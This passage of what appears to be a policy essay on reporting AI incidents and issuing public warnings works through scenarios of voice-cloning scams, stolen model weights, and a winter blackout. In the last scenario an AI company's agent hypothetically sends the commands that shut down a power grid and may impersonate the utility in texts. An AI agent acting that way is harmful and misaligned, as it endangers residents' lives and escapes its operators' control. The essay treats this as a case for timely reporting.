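The state's attorney general could then publish the FBI's December 2024 advice that families agree on a secret word to prove who is calling. Banks could do better by showing a message when a customer sets up an unusual transfer, telling them to hang up and call the relative on a number they already know. The warning would reach the right person just before the money leaves, without disturbing anyone else.

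If investigators found that the criminals had stolen the voices by breaking into a voice-assistant company, that company's customers would be identifiable. The company would then have 24 hours to tell them that criminals might have a copy of their voice.

### Stolen model weights

Suppose a developer learns from its logs on a Monday that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model. The thief can now run the model anywhere and remove its safeguards. California's law does not require the developer to report the theft until it leads to injury or damage, which might happen months later and somewhere the developer can't observe. The federal AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days. In the illustration, the developer must tell the warning centre by Tuesday.

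If thieves took a powerful AI model, officials could ask hospitals and power companies to install overdue security updates, and they could try to trace the copy. The public could do nothing yet, and an alert about the theft would leave people wondering how to respond. There is even a case for staying silent for the first few days, since the thieves may not know that anyone has noticed.

That case weakens with time. Customers, investors and voters have a fair interest in knowing that the company failed to protect the model, even though they can't undo the theft. Under the three tiers, they would never be told. A separate rule could require the company to publish an account of the theft within 30 days unless an official outside the company agreed to a longer delay.

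Now suppose that three weeks later criminals use the stolen model to attack a common brand of home router. Millions of people could now protect themselves by installing an update or switching the router off. Internet providers know which customers have the router, and they would have a day to tell them.

### A disabled power grid

Suppose the power fails in two counties at 6:10 on a January evening. The utility doesn't know why, and its phone lines are jammed. (Hackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 also flooded a utility's call centre so that people couldn't report the outage.) The cold alone makes the outage a danger to life, and residents can take precautions, so it meets the trigger for a public warning whether or not AI is involved.

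The utility phones the emergency official at 6:15. Under the illustration, a decision is due by 6:45 and an alert by 7:00. The official should go faster if possible, because many phone masts have only a few hours of battery power. A template would help, since most of the message is the same in any winter blackout:

> State Emergency Management: Power is out in Franklin and Marlow counties and may stay off all night. Run generators outdoors only; their fumes can kill. If you depend on electric medical equipment, go to the nearest fire station now. Call 911 only for emergencies. The next update is at 8 PM on 89.7 FM.

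This message is just over 300 characters, so it fits on an American phone. It names a radio station because phones may be dead by the next update. The advice will help only if the fire stations have generators and know that people are coming, and someone has to arrange that long before January.

At 9:00 an AI company discovers that one of its agents sent the commands that shut down the power grid. Because lives are at risk, the company has one hour to tell the warning centre. The engineers need this information most, because if they restore power without first blocking the agent, it might shut the grid down again.

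Residents don't need to hear about the agent that night unless it changes what they should do. It might, if the agent had also been sending messages in the utility's name. The 10 o'clock broadcast could then tell people to ignore texts about the outage and trust only the radio. If that advice turned out to be wrong, the station would need to correct it straight away, because people might be ignoring genuine texts.
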